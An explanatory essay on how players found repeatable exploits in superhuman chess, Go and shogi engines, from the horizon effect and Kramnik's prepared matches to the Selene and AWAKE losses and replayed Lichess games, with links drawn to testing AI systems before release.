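# How people found weaknesses in superhuman game engines, and what that says about testing AI systems

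## How game engines work and what counts as an exploit

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess or Go. Researchers call the strongest engines superhuman, meaning that they beat the best human players under ordinary match conditions. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, in a six-game match in 1997, and the Go engine ELF OpenGo later won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

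A superhuman game engine can still be beaten. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how a member of the research team, a Go expert far below the engine's level, learned a single method and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked bot running KataGo, the strongest Go engine then available to the public. People have been finding and sharing such methods for about fifty years, while developers have tried to repair the faults. Developers of other AI systems, including language models, face a similar problem before a release, because they cannot tell from good average performance where a determined person can make the system fail.

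A program can beat every champion and still lose to a weaker player who knows one trick, partly because of how engines choose their moves and partly because of what a rating measures.

### Tree search with a hand-written evaluation

The older design goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which began by ruling out perfect play. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves, there are some 10^120 ways for a game to go, and a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon instead proposed searching a few moves ahead and scoring the positions at the end with a formula. The formula counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with 200 for the king so that losing it outweighs everything else. It subtracts half a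 point for each pawn with certain weaknesses and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is White's total minus Black's.

The program uses these scores to choose a move, on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth only the lowest of its three scores. Those minimums are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. A deeper search alternates between minimums and maximums in the same way, and programmers call this procedure minimax. Later programs added a shortcut called alpha–beta pruning. Once one reply to White's second move scores below +1, the program can drop that move without scoring the other replies. This doesn't change the chosen move, and the program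 uses the time saved to search deeper.

Deep Blue followed this plan on a very large scale. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the 1997 machine had 480 chess chips, averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, and scored positions on more than 8,000 features. In three minutes it could search every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies (a ply is one move by one player) and selected lines further. The designers chose the features, and added several after seeing specific faults in the 1996 match, which Kasparov won. The engine could find anything they left out of the formula only by searching far enough to run into it.

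### The horizon effect

Every such search has to stop somewhere, and the formula then scores the board as it stands. Shannon saw that if the search stops just after White has captured a queen, White appears to be a queen ahead, even when Black is about to take a queen back. Programs therefore continue past the stopping point with a quiescence search, which usually plays out captures until the position is quiet.

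A program that searches to a fixed depth and then examines only captures can miss a threat that lies just past that depth. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the resulting errors the horizon effect, and a year later gave a worked example in a doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). A white bishop stands on a4, and Black's pawns are closing in on it. A human player sees at once that the bishop is lost. The program searches three plies and then plays out captures. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black pushes a pawn to c4, trapping the bishop, and the capture search correctly finds the loss. So the program tries other first moves and finds a pawn push that attacks a black knight. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats to b3, and the three plies are used up. Black's next move, the pawn push to c4, is not a capture, so the capture search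 skips it. The program scores this line as the loss of a pawn rather than a bishop, so it gives away the pawn.

On the next turn the threat is still there. Now the program can give up a rook for a bishop, which again pushes the loss of the trapped bishop past the third ply. By Shannon's values the trade loses 2 points and the trapped bishop is worth 3, so the trade scores better. When the bishop is finally captured, the program has lost 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 points, when it would have lost only 3 by accepting the loss at the start. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

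Searching deeper does not remove the problem. One early fix extended the most promising line by two plies to check that the danger had gone. This catches a threat that takes one move to carry out, but not one that takes two. Deep Blue's designers extended lines full of forcing moves, partly to handle positions where the losing side has many ways to delay. Even so, Campbell and colleagues noted that the handover between their software and hardware searches could itself produce horizon effects. The effect also has a reverse form, in which the program takes a small gain within its horizon and so loses a larger one just beyond it.

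An opponent who understands this can exploit it. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), first published in German in 1983, describes an endgame against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer of the time. White can capture a knight stuck in the corner, but then Black's king and pawns win easily. Friedel instead moved the white king away from the knight. The computer's natural winning move would now have let the king return and take the knight within the computer's search depth, so the computer gave up a pawn to delay the capture, and two moves later it gave up another. With those pawns gone, White took the knight and had a draw. Moving the king away would be silly against a person, but Friedel recommended it against this machine at level 3.

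### Neural networks trained by self-play

The newer design replaces the hand-written formula with a neural network that learns from games the program plays against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero established this design, and KataGo follows it. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move (the policy output) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value output).

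A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then improves on the network's first guess. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, set out the common template, which is a short routine repeated many times. The engine starts at the current position and walks down the tree of moves it has already examined. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

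Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of earlier walks through that move, P is the policy output's probability for it, n is the number of earlier walks through the move, N is the number through the position, and c is a constant. Moves that have done well score highly, and so do plausible moves that the search has hardly tried. When the walk arrives at a new position, the engine adds it to the tree, runs the network on it, and carries the value estimate back up the path to update the averages. After a fixed number of rounds it plays a move, usually the one it has explored most. Go players count these rounds as visits, and more visits mean stronger play.

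The engine trains by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network's policy output towards the moves that the search rated highest, and its value output towards the actual winner. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. After enough training, KataGo's network was competitive with top professionals even without search.

Engines have since combined the two designs. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, keeps the older kind of search but scores positions with a small neural network. In either design, scoring errors carry over into the search. A good player can often guess where a hand-written formula might go wrong, because its errors come from things its author forgot. It is much harder to guess which positions a network will score badly, though they are likely to be ones that its training games rarely reached.

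### What a rating leaves out

Strength in chess and Go usually means an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The system gives each player one number. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

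A rating summarises an engine's results against all opponents in one number, so a failure against one opponent can have little effect on it. Suppose an engine scores 60 percent in 990 games against opponents who all have the same rating. The formula puts it about 70 points above them. If we add ten games against another opponent with that rating, who knows a trick that beats the engine every time, its overall score drops to 59.4 percent and its lead to about 66 points. Nobody looking at the rating would notice the weakness, and a trick that no one has found yet doesn't affect the rating at all.

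The formula also assumes that rating differences add up. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, then A must be 400 above C and should beat C nearly always. But with real players, A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C beats A. The game is then called non-transitive, and no set of Elo ratings can describe the results. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively would get equal ratings, so the formula would predict an even contest in every pairing, even though one side would always win. Li and colleagues, who had to compare programs across more than 400 games, used ranking methods that allow for such cycles.

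### Exploitability

A worst-case measure asks how much the best possible opponent could gain. Take a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. Let s be the engine's fixed strategy, let t be any strategy for the opponent, and let u(t, s) be the opponent's average winnings when the two meet. The value of the game, v, is what the opponent can expect when both sides play perfectly. Then

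exploitability of s = (the largest u(t, s) over all t) − v

The strategy t that reaches this maximum is the best response to s. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no opponent, however well informed, can average more than v against s.

A rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game is symmetric, so v = 0.

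| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

The best response is to play paper every time, and the exploitability is 0.25. Mixing the three replies cannot do better, because a mixture's result is an average of the values in the last column. Against a field made up equally of rock, paper and scissors players, the biased player breaks even, as a perfect player would, so the two would have the same rating. The exploiter is also easy to beat. Someone who always plays paper loses every round to someone who always plays scissors, and so has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

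A chess engine that always plays the same move in the same position is either fully exploitable or not exploitable at all. Chess has no hidden information and no element of chance, so under perfect play every position is a win for one side or a draw. Most people assume the starting position is a draw. If it is, and a win scores 1 and a draw 0, then an engine that loses to any sequence of moves has an exploitability of 1, because the same sequence will beat it every time. Shannon warned in 1950 that an opponent who won once could repeat the game and "win continuously". He suggested that the machine choose at random among moves of nearly equal value. This makes a memorised sequence unreliable, but it doesn't prevent an opponent from using a general method that works from many different positions.

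Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for large games. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, far too many to search for the true best response. But people can look for an opponent that beats the engine, and that opponent's margin over v is a lower bound on exploitability. A failed search for weaknesses gives no matching upper bound, because the search may just have been poor.

### Why self-play need not remove weaknesses

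Self-play might remove exploitable weaknesses, because throughout training the engine faces an opponent that is trying to beat it. Some theory supports this. Certain idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and in a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

The simplest form of self-play has no such guarantee. Suppose the first version of a program always plays rock, and each new version is trained to beat the last. The second version plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every game, so progress looks perfect, but exploitability stays at 1. Training each version against the average of all earlier ones fixes this in rock-paper-scissors, where the average approaches playing each move a third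 of the time. But the proof assumes an exact best response at every stage, which no one can compute for Go.

Wang and colleagues found an attacking program that beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but that loses to most amateurs. This cycle is a counterexample to a reasonable argument that strong engines would avoid the problem. Czarnecki and colleagues had proposed in 2020 that real games become more transitive as skill rises, so that cycles are common among beginners and mostly vanish near the top. Cycles probably explain only part of the weakness. Self-play also produces training data only from positions that the engine and its copies steer into, so it tends to remove the exploits that are easy to stumble on and leave those that neither copy had any reason to try. Training against a varied population of opponents may help, but it takes more computing.

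### Exploits, luck and sound risk

An exploit is a repeatable way for a weaker player to make a particular engine fail. Friedel's king move against the Sensory 9 qualifies, but several other kinds of loss do not.

A lucky win doesn't count as an exploit because it can't be repeated reliably. Shannon estimated that a player choosing moves at random would have a probability of about 10^−75 of beating Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world champion. Less extreme flukes are harder to distinguish from exploits after one game, so the natural check is to try the same thing again on the same version of the engine.

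An exploit must also rely on something specific to the engine, not just on stronger play. Someone who beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer, or by letting the copy search more deeply, would learn little about KataGo's particular faults. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a cycle in which the attacker beats the engine, the engine beats an ordinary player, and that player beats the attacker. In that case, the attacker must be using something specific to the engine. They also tracked how much computing the attack needed.

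The hardest losses to distinguish from exploits are those that good strategy makes unavoidable. In chess and Go, a player who loses from a drawn position has made a mistake, but in games with hidden information a player can lose without making one. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares to which their own pieces can move, nobody announces check, and the game ends when someone captures a king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this game. Obscuro beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 241 points, but any beginner has a small chance of beating it almost at once.

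The losing line runs 1. c4 d5 2. Qa4+ d4, after which White's queen takes the black king. Black could have blocked the queen's path, but Black cannot see whether White is threatening the king with the queen or going after a pawn, and no reply fully deals with both. A Black player who always guarded the king would keep losing the pawn. Good play therefore means choosing at random among several moves, which sometimes leaves the king exposed when White attacks it. A player who never randomised would do even worse, because an opponent who knew the strategy could predict every hidden move and would in effect see the whole board, while the player still saw only part of it.

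Obscuro therefore aims for an approximate equilibrium and does not try to model its opponent. AlphaZero-style search would not work here because, as Li and colleagues point out, it cannot minimise exploitability when information is hidden. In 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself, ten ended within six moves a side, and an uncovered queen attack of this sort decided all ten. Zhang and Sandholm think that most or all of those games were consistent with optimal play. If Obscuro's strategy is sound, an opponent who tries the queen attack every time will win a few games quickly but do worse in the others, so their average result will not improve and the attack is not an exploit.

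This evidence does not rule out real exploits in Obscuro. Its equilibrium is approximate, and it limits itself to at most three candidate moves at a time. With that limit, it scored 70 percent against an unrestricted version, but that result does not show whether someone who studied the narrower repertoire could exploit it. The human champion had only one night, between the two halves of the match, to search ten games for weaknesses. Any claimed exploit also needs to be compared with the right baseline. White scored 57.5 percent when Obscuro played itself, so a challenger who scored 57 percent with the white pieces would not have demonstrated an exploit.

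## Prepared matches against fixed engines in chess and shogi

Obscuro's human opponent had one night and ten games to look for weaknesses, but some chess and shogi professionals had months to prepare and a copy of the program to practise on. We can learn more from their matches than from casual games because the organisers often decided in advance what the player could study and whether the developers could still change the program.

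In anti-computer play, a player chooses moves to exploit an engine's known weaknesses rather than for their general strength. This works best if the engine in the match is the same version the player studied, so some match rules required a frozen version that the developers could not change until the match was over.

### Levy's waiting style

David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1978 he played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, and won 3½–1½. Six years later he beat Cray Blitz, then the world computer champion, by 4–0.

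According to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), a history of computer chess by a grandmaster and a computer scientist, Levy's strategy against Cray Blitz was to "do nothing but do it very well". He made quiet, solid moves and waited. With no captures or threats to calculate, a program gets little help from its search and has to rely on its scoring formula. It still has to move, and programs of that time often chose an aggressive or weakening move whose damage appeared only well beyond the moves they had searched. Pawns cannot go backwards, so some of this damage was permanent. After enough small mistakes, Levy had a winning position without having taken much risk.

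Müller and Schaeffer list several weaknesses of the programs of the early 1990s. The programs played poorly in quiet positions and in closed ones, where the pawns block each other and a player has to arrange pieces behind them long before anything happens. They would accept a free pawn even if taking it exposed the king. They counted a trapped bishop at nearly full value although it would never move again, and they misjudged many endgames. An unusual opening move could also take a program out of its opening book, its store of prepared moves.

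Every program of the period had some of these faults, so Levy could plan his approach from a general knowledge of how programs chose moves, without needing a secret about Cray Blitz in particular. But he also had to survive the program's tactics while he waited. In December 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue. A year earlier Deep Thought had become the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. We can't tell from the match result whether Deep Thought played quiet positions better than Cray Blitz or calculated too well for Levy to hold out.

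Programs generally gained on human players over time. Each year from 1986 to 1997, the Aegon tournament in The Hague paired equal numbers of people and programs. The early human teams were mostly local players, some proud of their anti-computer play, and in 1988 they won 53 points to 43. By 1997 the human team included grandmasters, but it lost that year, 148½ to 151½.

### Kasparov and a program that kept changing

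Kasparov lost the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue, then won three and drew two to win the match 4–2. For the 1997 match, IBM's team could study hundreds of his games, but IBM gave him none of Deep Blue's recent games. The rules also let the developers change the program between games, and IBM said they used these breaks to fix weaknesses the match had revealed.

That made it hard for Kasparov to apply lessons from one game to the next. He won the first game, lost the second, and drew the next three. In the sixth he made a serious mistake very early and lost the match 3½–2½. He blamed tiredness and his unhappiness with IBM's conduct, and he suspected that people had intervened in the second game, which IBM denied. IBM then refused a rematch and dismantled the machine, so nobody could look for a repeatable way to beat the 1997 version.

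Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, concluded that Kasparov had been a much stronger player than Deep Blue in 1997 and had lost his nerve. In a foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he describes going through the match games with Fritz, a commercial program, running on his laptop. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue about nine times in ten when the move depended on deep calculation, and when it depended on general judgement, Kramnik usually thought Fritz's choice was slightly better. This is one expert's opinion after the event, but he had a good reason to get it right, since he was about to play Fritz himself.

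### Kramnik and Kasparov against Fritz

Kramnik played Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002, on terms that Kasparov had not had. The developers froze the program before the first game and gave Kramnik a copy to practise with for several months. If a game went past 56 moves, he could adjourn until the next day and analyse the position overnight with his copy.

After four games Kramnik led 3–1. He won the second and third as Levy had recommended, playing conservatively for lasting advantages that lay beyond the program's search. In the fifth game he blundered away a piece. In the sixth, still a point ahead, he gave up a piece for an attack, the kind of play engines defend against best. Fritz found a defence and Kramnik resigned, though later analysis suggested that Fritz probably could not have forced a win from the final position. The last two games were draws, and the match ended 4–4.

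Months of practice had helped Kramnik find positions that Fritz played badly. He still blundered, and he lost the lead partly because he stopped playing in the style he had prepared.

Kasparov had a similar experience in November 2003 against X3D Fritz, which he played on a virtual board through 3D glasses. He blundered and lost the second of the four games. In the third he aimed for a closed position, with the pawns locked. A breakthrough in such a position can take a dozen quiet preparatory moves, which may put it further ahead than the program could search. Kasparov won the game and drew the match 2–2. Müller and Schaeffer list closed positions among the weaknesses of programs from ten years earlier, and much faster hardware had not removed this weakness.

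Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in late 2006, when the program examined eight million positions a second. He received a copy in mid-October, about six weeks before the first game. After that, the developers could update only the opening book, and Kramnik could see the book moves on the program's display for as long as it was using them. He kept to closed, positional chess for five games and drew four of them. Several commentators thought he missed a win in the first. He lost the second when, in an even position, he overlooked Fritz's threat of checkmate in one move. He needed a win in the last game to level the match, but he chose a sharper opening and lost the game, and the match 4–2.

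The match would have been close without the missed checkmate, but Kramnik did not win a game. His preparation gave him positions in which he was hard to beat, but did not reveal a weakness he could exploit.

### Shogi professionals and borrowed programs

Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess, played on a nine-by-nine board. Players can later drop pieces they capture back on the board as their own. Shogi has many more possible moves than chess, and programs took longer to catch up with the professionals. When they did, Dwango, the company behind the video site Niconico, sponsored a series of public matches called Denou-sen.

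The first match, in January 2012, was a single game between Kunio Yonenaga, a retired champion who led the Japan Shogi Association, and Bonkras, the reigning computer champion. *世界コンピュータ将棋選手権の歴史（６）* (瀧澤, 2020), a history of the computer championship by Takenobu Takizawa of Waseda University, describes how Yonenaga prepared. Bonkras's developer supplied a computer with the program on it, and Yonenaga played many practice games. The developer of Bonanza, an earlier program related to Bonkras, also told him that an odd king move at the start would make programs of this family behave strangely.

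Yonenaga played the king move. For a time he seemed to be containing Bonkras's pieces, but the program broke through and forced checkmate. He lost despite having the program, plenty of practice and inside knowledge of a weakness. An expert could predict the program's strange behaviour in the opening, but it wasn't severe enough to decide the game.

Bonanza's author published its source code in 2009, and 瀧澤 counts five programs using it in the 2011 championship and ten in 2013. A fault in the shared code could therefore turn up in several opponents at once.

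Five professionals then played five programs in each of the next three years. In 2013 the professionals won one game, drew one and lost three. One of the losers, Hiroyuki Miura, chose trusted opening theory over anti-computer play against GPS Shogi, which ran on 667 processors. In 2014 the organisers limited every program to a single six-core processor. They also barred changes to the programs after a qualifying tournament the previous November, and let the professionals practise against the qualified programs. The professionals still lost 4–1.

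In 2015 the professionals won 3–2. Slides from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, 人工知能学会 (2014), which someone must have updated after their listed date, describe that year's conditions. Each program ran on one fixed computer, and the organisers froze the software several months ahead and lent it to the professionals. Shintaro Saito beat the program Apery in the opening game, and the slides give no special reason for that result. Two other programs also lost, and the slides record Selene's loss as a foul and AWAKE's as a bug.

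### The bishop that did not promote

Takuya Nagase played Selene on 21 March 2015. In shogi, most pieces can promote when they move into, within or out of the three ranks farthest from their owner. Promotion is optional, but a promoted bishop keeps its diagonal moves and can also step one square forwards, backwards or sideways, so players nearly always promote it.

Lecture slides from Kindai University, 情報論理工学研究室's *ルール通りに動くゲームAIの作成*, go through the end of the game as a warning to students who are writing game programs:

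1. Selene, playing first, put a pawn on 2七 (second file, seventh rank), inside Nagase's promotion zone.
2. Nagase captured the pawn with his bishop, gave check to Selene's king, and left the bishop unpromoted.
3. Selene failed to recognise the unpromoted bishop move. It answered with a silver general on 2二, near the opposite edge of the board, as if there were no check.
4. Shogi's rules forbid a player to leave the king in check, so Selene lost at once.

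According to the slides from 情報論理工学研究室, beginners who write shogi programs easily forget to include legal moves in which a pawn, bishop or rook could promote but doesn't. A programmer might also leave these moves out on purpose to save search time, since they rarely help. They can help because a player may not give checkmate by dropping a pawn, and leaving a bishop unpromoted can turn that checkmate into a legal check. The lab gives an example from 1983, when Koji Tanigawa, then the Meijin titleholder, declined to promote a bishop against Yasuharu Oyama. A few moves later he gave check by dropping a pawn, which would have been illegal if the bishop had been promoted.

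In another example from the slides, a professional used the same rule in defence in 2008. He left a bishop unpromoted, which prevented his opponent from making a pawn drop that would otherwise have won. So Nagase's move was unusual but part of ordinary shogi, and a program that cannot handle it does not fully implement the rules.

This failure differed from the errors that Levy and Kramnik relied on. They had to outplay the program for many moves after it misjudged a position, whereas the game against Selene was over one move after the check. A faster search would not have helped, because a search can only look at the moves that the program is written to consider.

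Selene's tournament results gave little hint of the problem. It won all seven of its first-round games in the 2012 championship, and in 2014 it beat Ponanza, which finished second. We don't know whether those versions had the same gap. If they did, games against other programs were unlikely to reveal it, since there is little reason to leave a bishop unpromoted in ordinary play. Nagase had a reason to do so because he was looking for ways this program might fail.

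### The bishop with no way out

Chikara Akutsu played AWAKE on 11 April, in the last game of the series, with the score at 2–2. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence attributes his win to a trap he had found while studying the program beforehand. By the usual account, an amateur had found the same trap earlier, in a public challenge that offered a prize for beating AWAKE.

The trap used the drop rule. Akutsu, who moved first, arranged his pieces so that AWAKE could drop a bishop deep in his territory. The drop looked attractive, but the bishop would have no safe way back and Akutsu could win it. AWAKE dropped the bishop, and its programmer then resigned for it at move 21. Shogi players count each side's moves separately, so each player had made only ten or eleven. The games of the two previous years had lasted between 83 and 230 moves.

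AWAKE's mistake looks like a case of the horizon effect, much like Berliner's trapped bishop. If so, "bug" is a loose word for it, because AWAKE made a legal move that it had misjudged, rather than breaking the rules of the game as Selene did.

Players also had to exploit the two faults differently. A player facing Selene could wait for any chance to give check with an unpromoted bishop. AWAKE's opponent had to build a particular arrangement in the opening and rely on the program to respond as it had in practice. This was reasonable because the rules did not allow changes to the program. Otherwise, a developer who had seen the amateur's win could have tried to repair it before April.

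### Whether such wins were proper

Some people in Japan thought that professionals should not win in this way. *戦略的状況において事前情報はプレーヤーの行動に影響を及ぼすか* (矢野, 2017), a student thesis from Kochi University of Technology, accepts that a player may prepare for a particular opponent but treats tricks as a separate matter. It quotes Nagase as saying he wanted to skip the middle game, where a program shows its real strength, and takes this as a sign that he was avoiding the contest. The thesis suggests that the professionals let the machines' reputation intimidate them and so did not play their best.

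To test this idea, 矢野 ran an experiment with a simplified poker game using one ace and three kings. In one session 24 people played each other, and in another 20 people played a computer, for 50 rounds each. 矢野 told the second group that their opponent followed a Nash equilibrium and was hard to outguess. When players held a king and faced a bet, they called rather than folded 71.5 percent of the time against people and 43 percent of the time against the computer. A player following the equilibrium strategy would call 75 percent of the time.

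People played more timidly against the computer, but this doesn't mean that they played worse. At an equilibrium, a player mixes two choices only when both have the same average payoff. The computer always played its equilibrium strategy, so players lost nothing by folding more often. Nagase and Akutsu's supposedly distorted play also won both games, whatever they felt about their opponents.

A better objection is that the 2015 series was not a clean comparison of playing strength. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence calls it in effect a handicap match in the professionals' favour. They could study fixed opponents for months, while the programs' developers could make no adjustments in reply. Kasparov's 1997 match was not a clean comparison either, but his complaint was the reverse, that IBM could study him and alter the machine while he prepared without its recent games.

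The 3–2 score overstates how strong the professionals were at shogi relative to the programs, but the two disputed games were the most informative of the five about whether the programs had exploitable faults. The rules permitted the methods used in both games, and professionals had said before the series that they were playing to win.

### Whether access mattered more than strength

The matches with well-documented rules only partly support what the cases of Selene and AWAKE suggest, that access to a program matters more than the strength of the player.

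| Match | Access beforehand | Changes allowed | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov v Deep Blue, 1997 | No recent games | Between games | 2½ of 6 |
| Kramnik v Deep Fritz, 2002 | A copy for several months | None | 4 of 8 |
| Kramnik v Deep Fritz, 2006 | A copy for about six weeks | Opening book only | 2 of 6 |
| Denou-sen, 2014 | Practice on the programs | None | 1 of 5 |
| Denou-sen, 2015 | Programs on loan for months | None | 3 of 5 |

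The chess scores should be adjusted for the programs' improvement over time. Müller and Schaeffer head the chapters of their history with what look like rough ratings for the programs of each period, which are 2750 for 1996–97, 2850 for 1998–2003, and 3000 or more after that. Kasparov was rated 2775 in 1989, and Kramnik was rated 2770 in 2000. With these ratings, the Elo formula gives Kasparov an expected score of about 3.2 points in each six-game match against Deep Blue. He scored 4 in 1996 and 2½ in 1997. Kramnik's expected score was about 3.1 in 2002, when he scored 4, and about 1.3 in 2006, when he scored 2.

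Kramnik therefore did better than expected both times he had a copy of the program, and Kasparov did worse than expected in 1997, when he had no recent games to study. This is what we would see if access helped. But each of the four differences is less than one point, so a single blunder could explain any of them. The ratings are also crude, and the estimates for the programs may be partly based on these matches.

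The shogi series offer a closer comparison, because access was much the same in 2014 and 2015 but the professionals won one game out of five in the first year and three out of five in the second. Even that difference could be luck. If their four wins were scattered at random over the ten games, at least three would land in 2015 about 26 percent of the time. Without the games against Selene and AWAKE, the professionals won one out of three in 2015, which is not far from their 2014 result.

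Playing a known opponent a second time helped one player but not another. Kohei Funae lost to a program called Tsutsukana in April 2013 and beat the same version that December. Tatsuya Sugai lost to Shueso in March 2014, then lost again in July in a game that allowed each player eight hours and took almost 20 hours in total.

Studying the program in advance also failed to produce a win against Ponanza, the strongest program. Takayuki Yamasaki studied a borrowed copy before their 2016 match and lost 2–0 (瀧澤, 2016, *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May, 2016)*). In 2017 Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, lost to Ponanza by the same score.

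AWAKE, one of the programs that the professionals beat in 2015, was among the best in the world. It finished third in the championship that May, and in the qualifying round it was the only program to beat Ponanza, the eventual winner. Selene, which the professionals also beat, seems to have been weaker, since it lost all seven of its games in the championship final. Developers were free to change their programs for the championship, so these were not necessarily the versions that the professionals had faced. A weaker player than Akutsu had also reportedly beaten AWAKE with the same trap.

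Access seems to have decided a game when the program had a severe, repeatable fault that the player was willing to exploit. The player's strength then hardly mattered. When study revealed only a general tendency, such as Fritz's poor handling of quiet positions, the player had to be one of the best in the world to exploit it. Yonenaga's king move seems to have targeted one of these milder faults. The professionals who played in 2014 may have missed severe faults in their opponents, or there may have been none. Some may also have used their practice time to prepare for a normal game, as Miura had done in 2013 and as the critics of Nagase and Akutsu would have preferred.

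The evidence from these matches also ends just as the engines became clearly superhuman. After Kramnik's defeat in 2006, the computer scientist Monty Newborn said of further matches, "The science is done." The Denou-sen series ended after Sato's defeat. Stopping made sense if the question was who plays better, but professionals then no longer spent months with a frozen copy of an engine, so we can't tell from these matches whether later versions had a fault like Selene's.

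## Chess and Arimaa engines open to anyone

While a few professionals prepared for matches, many more people played engines on internet chess servers, for free and as often as they liked. A professional in the Denou-sen had one game that counted, whereas a regular on a server could lose fifty games to a program, find a method that worked in the next, and post the moves for others to copy.

One of the programs they played was Crafty, which the computer scientist Robert Hyatt wrote as a successor to Cray Blitz, the program Levy had beaten 4–0. Crafty played more than 100,000 server games in two years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Hyatt published the source code and wrote in Crafty's command documentation that the public version was exactly the one running on the Internet Chess Club (ICC), a leading server. Anyone could therefore look for a weakness at home and use it online, at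 least until the next release.

### Closed positions, fortresses and slow attacks

In a closed position, with the pawns locked, a program has to rely on its scoring formula, as it did in the quiet positions that Levy aimed for. The formula mostly counts pieces, and it counts rooks even when they have no open line to move along.

A fortress is an arrangement that the side with fewer pieces can defend indefinitely. *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand*, by the chess master Sam Copeland, includes an example by the physicist Roger Penrose in which Black has many extra pieces but can't use them. People quickly see that neither side can make progress, while engines evaluate the position as an easy win for Black. People can misjudge fortresses too. Copeland describes a game in which the grandmaster Arshak Petrosian took a queen that László Hazai had offered as bait in a closed position,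 and adds that an engine would also take it.

Such games usually end under the fifty-move rule, which gives a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. That is 100 plies, and even Deep Blue searched only about 12 plies on average. According to the list of changes Hyatt kept in Crafty's source file *main.c*, version 3.5 added a counter for the rule and scored a position as drawn when the count reached 100. A program searching 12 plies can't detect that draw until the count is at about 88.

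Blocked pawns also give a player time to prepare an attack on the king. The player brings pieces up one at a time, and since no single move threatens anything, the program may not defend until the attack is within its search horizon. Hyatt's notes describe two faults that made this easier against Crafty. The program would accept a cramped position to get a well-protected advanced pawn, although its own blocked pawns then kept its pieces from reaching the king. It also ignored king safety once the pieces left on the board were worth less than 16 points, when the opponent still had plenty of pieces to attack with.

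### Nakamura against Rybka

The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, on the Internet Chess Club in 2008. Rybka played White, and each side had three minutes for the whole game, with no time added per move. Copeland goes through the game in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*.

Rybka began with the Grob, a poor opening that Nakamura made no attempt to punish. He invited Rybka to gain space, and it pushed its pawns forward until the position was completely blocked. Then he gave up each of his rooks for a less valuable piece. By Shannon's values, the two trades put Rybka 4 points ahead, but with no open lines, it couldn't use its extra rooks.

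Both sides could now only shuffle their pieces behind the pawns, and the game was nearing a draw under the fifty-move rule. A draw scores 0, but by the same count Rybka would still be about 3 points ahead if it gave up a pawn to open the position. Rybka was built to pick the highest score, so it gave up the pawn. This was a serious mistake, because Nakamura's pieces could use the open lines too. Rybka could still have set up a fortress, but it was very short of time and missed the chance. Nakamura broke through, turned most of his pawns into bishops for fun, and gave checkmate on move 271.

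Rybka's search worked correctly, but the scores it compared were wrong. Rybka was actually choosing between a draw and a position it could lose, and its material count didn't reflect that. The time limit also mattered, since three minutes over 271 moves averages two thirds of a second per move. With more time, Rybka might have found the fortress and drawn.

Whether this counts as an exploit depends on how often it worked. Copeland, who watched these games live but admits to a slightly shaky memory of them, recalls that Nakamura and another strong player, Rustemov, first managed to draw by closing the position. They then found ways to win by trial and error, he recalls, because the engine kept making the same strategic mistakes. The draws therefore seem to have been repeatable, but for the wins we have one famous game and no count of the failed attempts.

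### Replaying a game

A patient beginner can beat a bot that always gives the same reply to the same move, without the grandmaster's judgement that Nakamura needed. *Common bugs of Lichess bots*, a post on the free server Lichess, demonstrates this on a weak bot called sargon-4ply. The author played one fast game, checked it afterwards with Stockfish, and found a missed chance to win a piece. In the next game the bot repeated its moves, so the author took the piece and reached an easily won endgame. From then on the author could enter the whole sequence of moves in advance.

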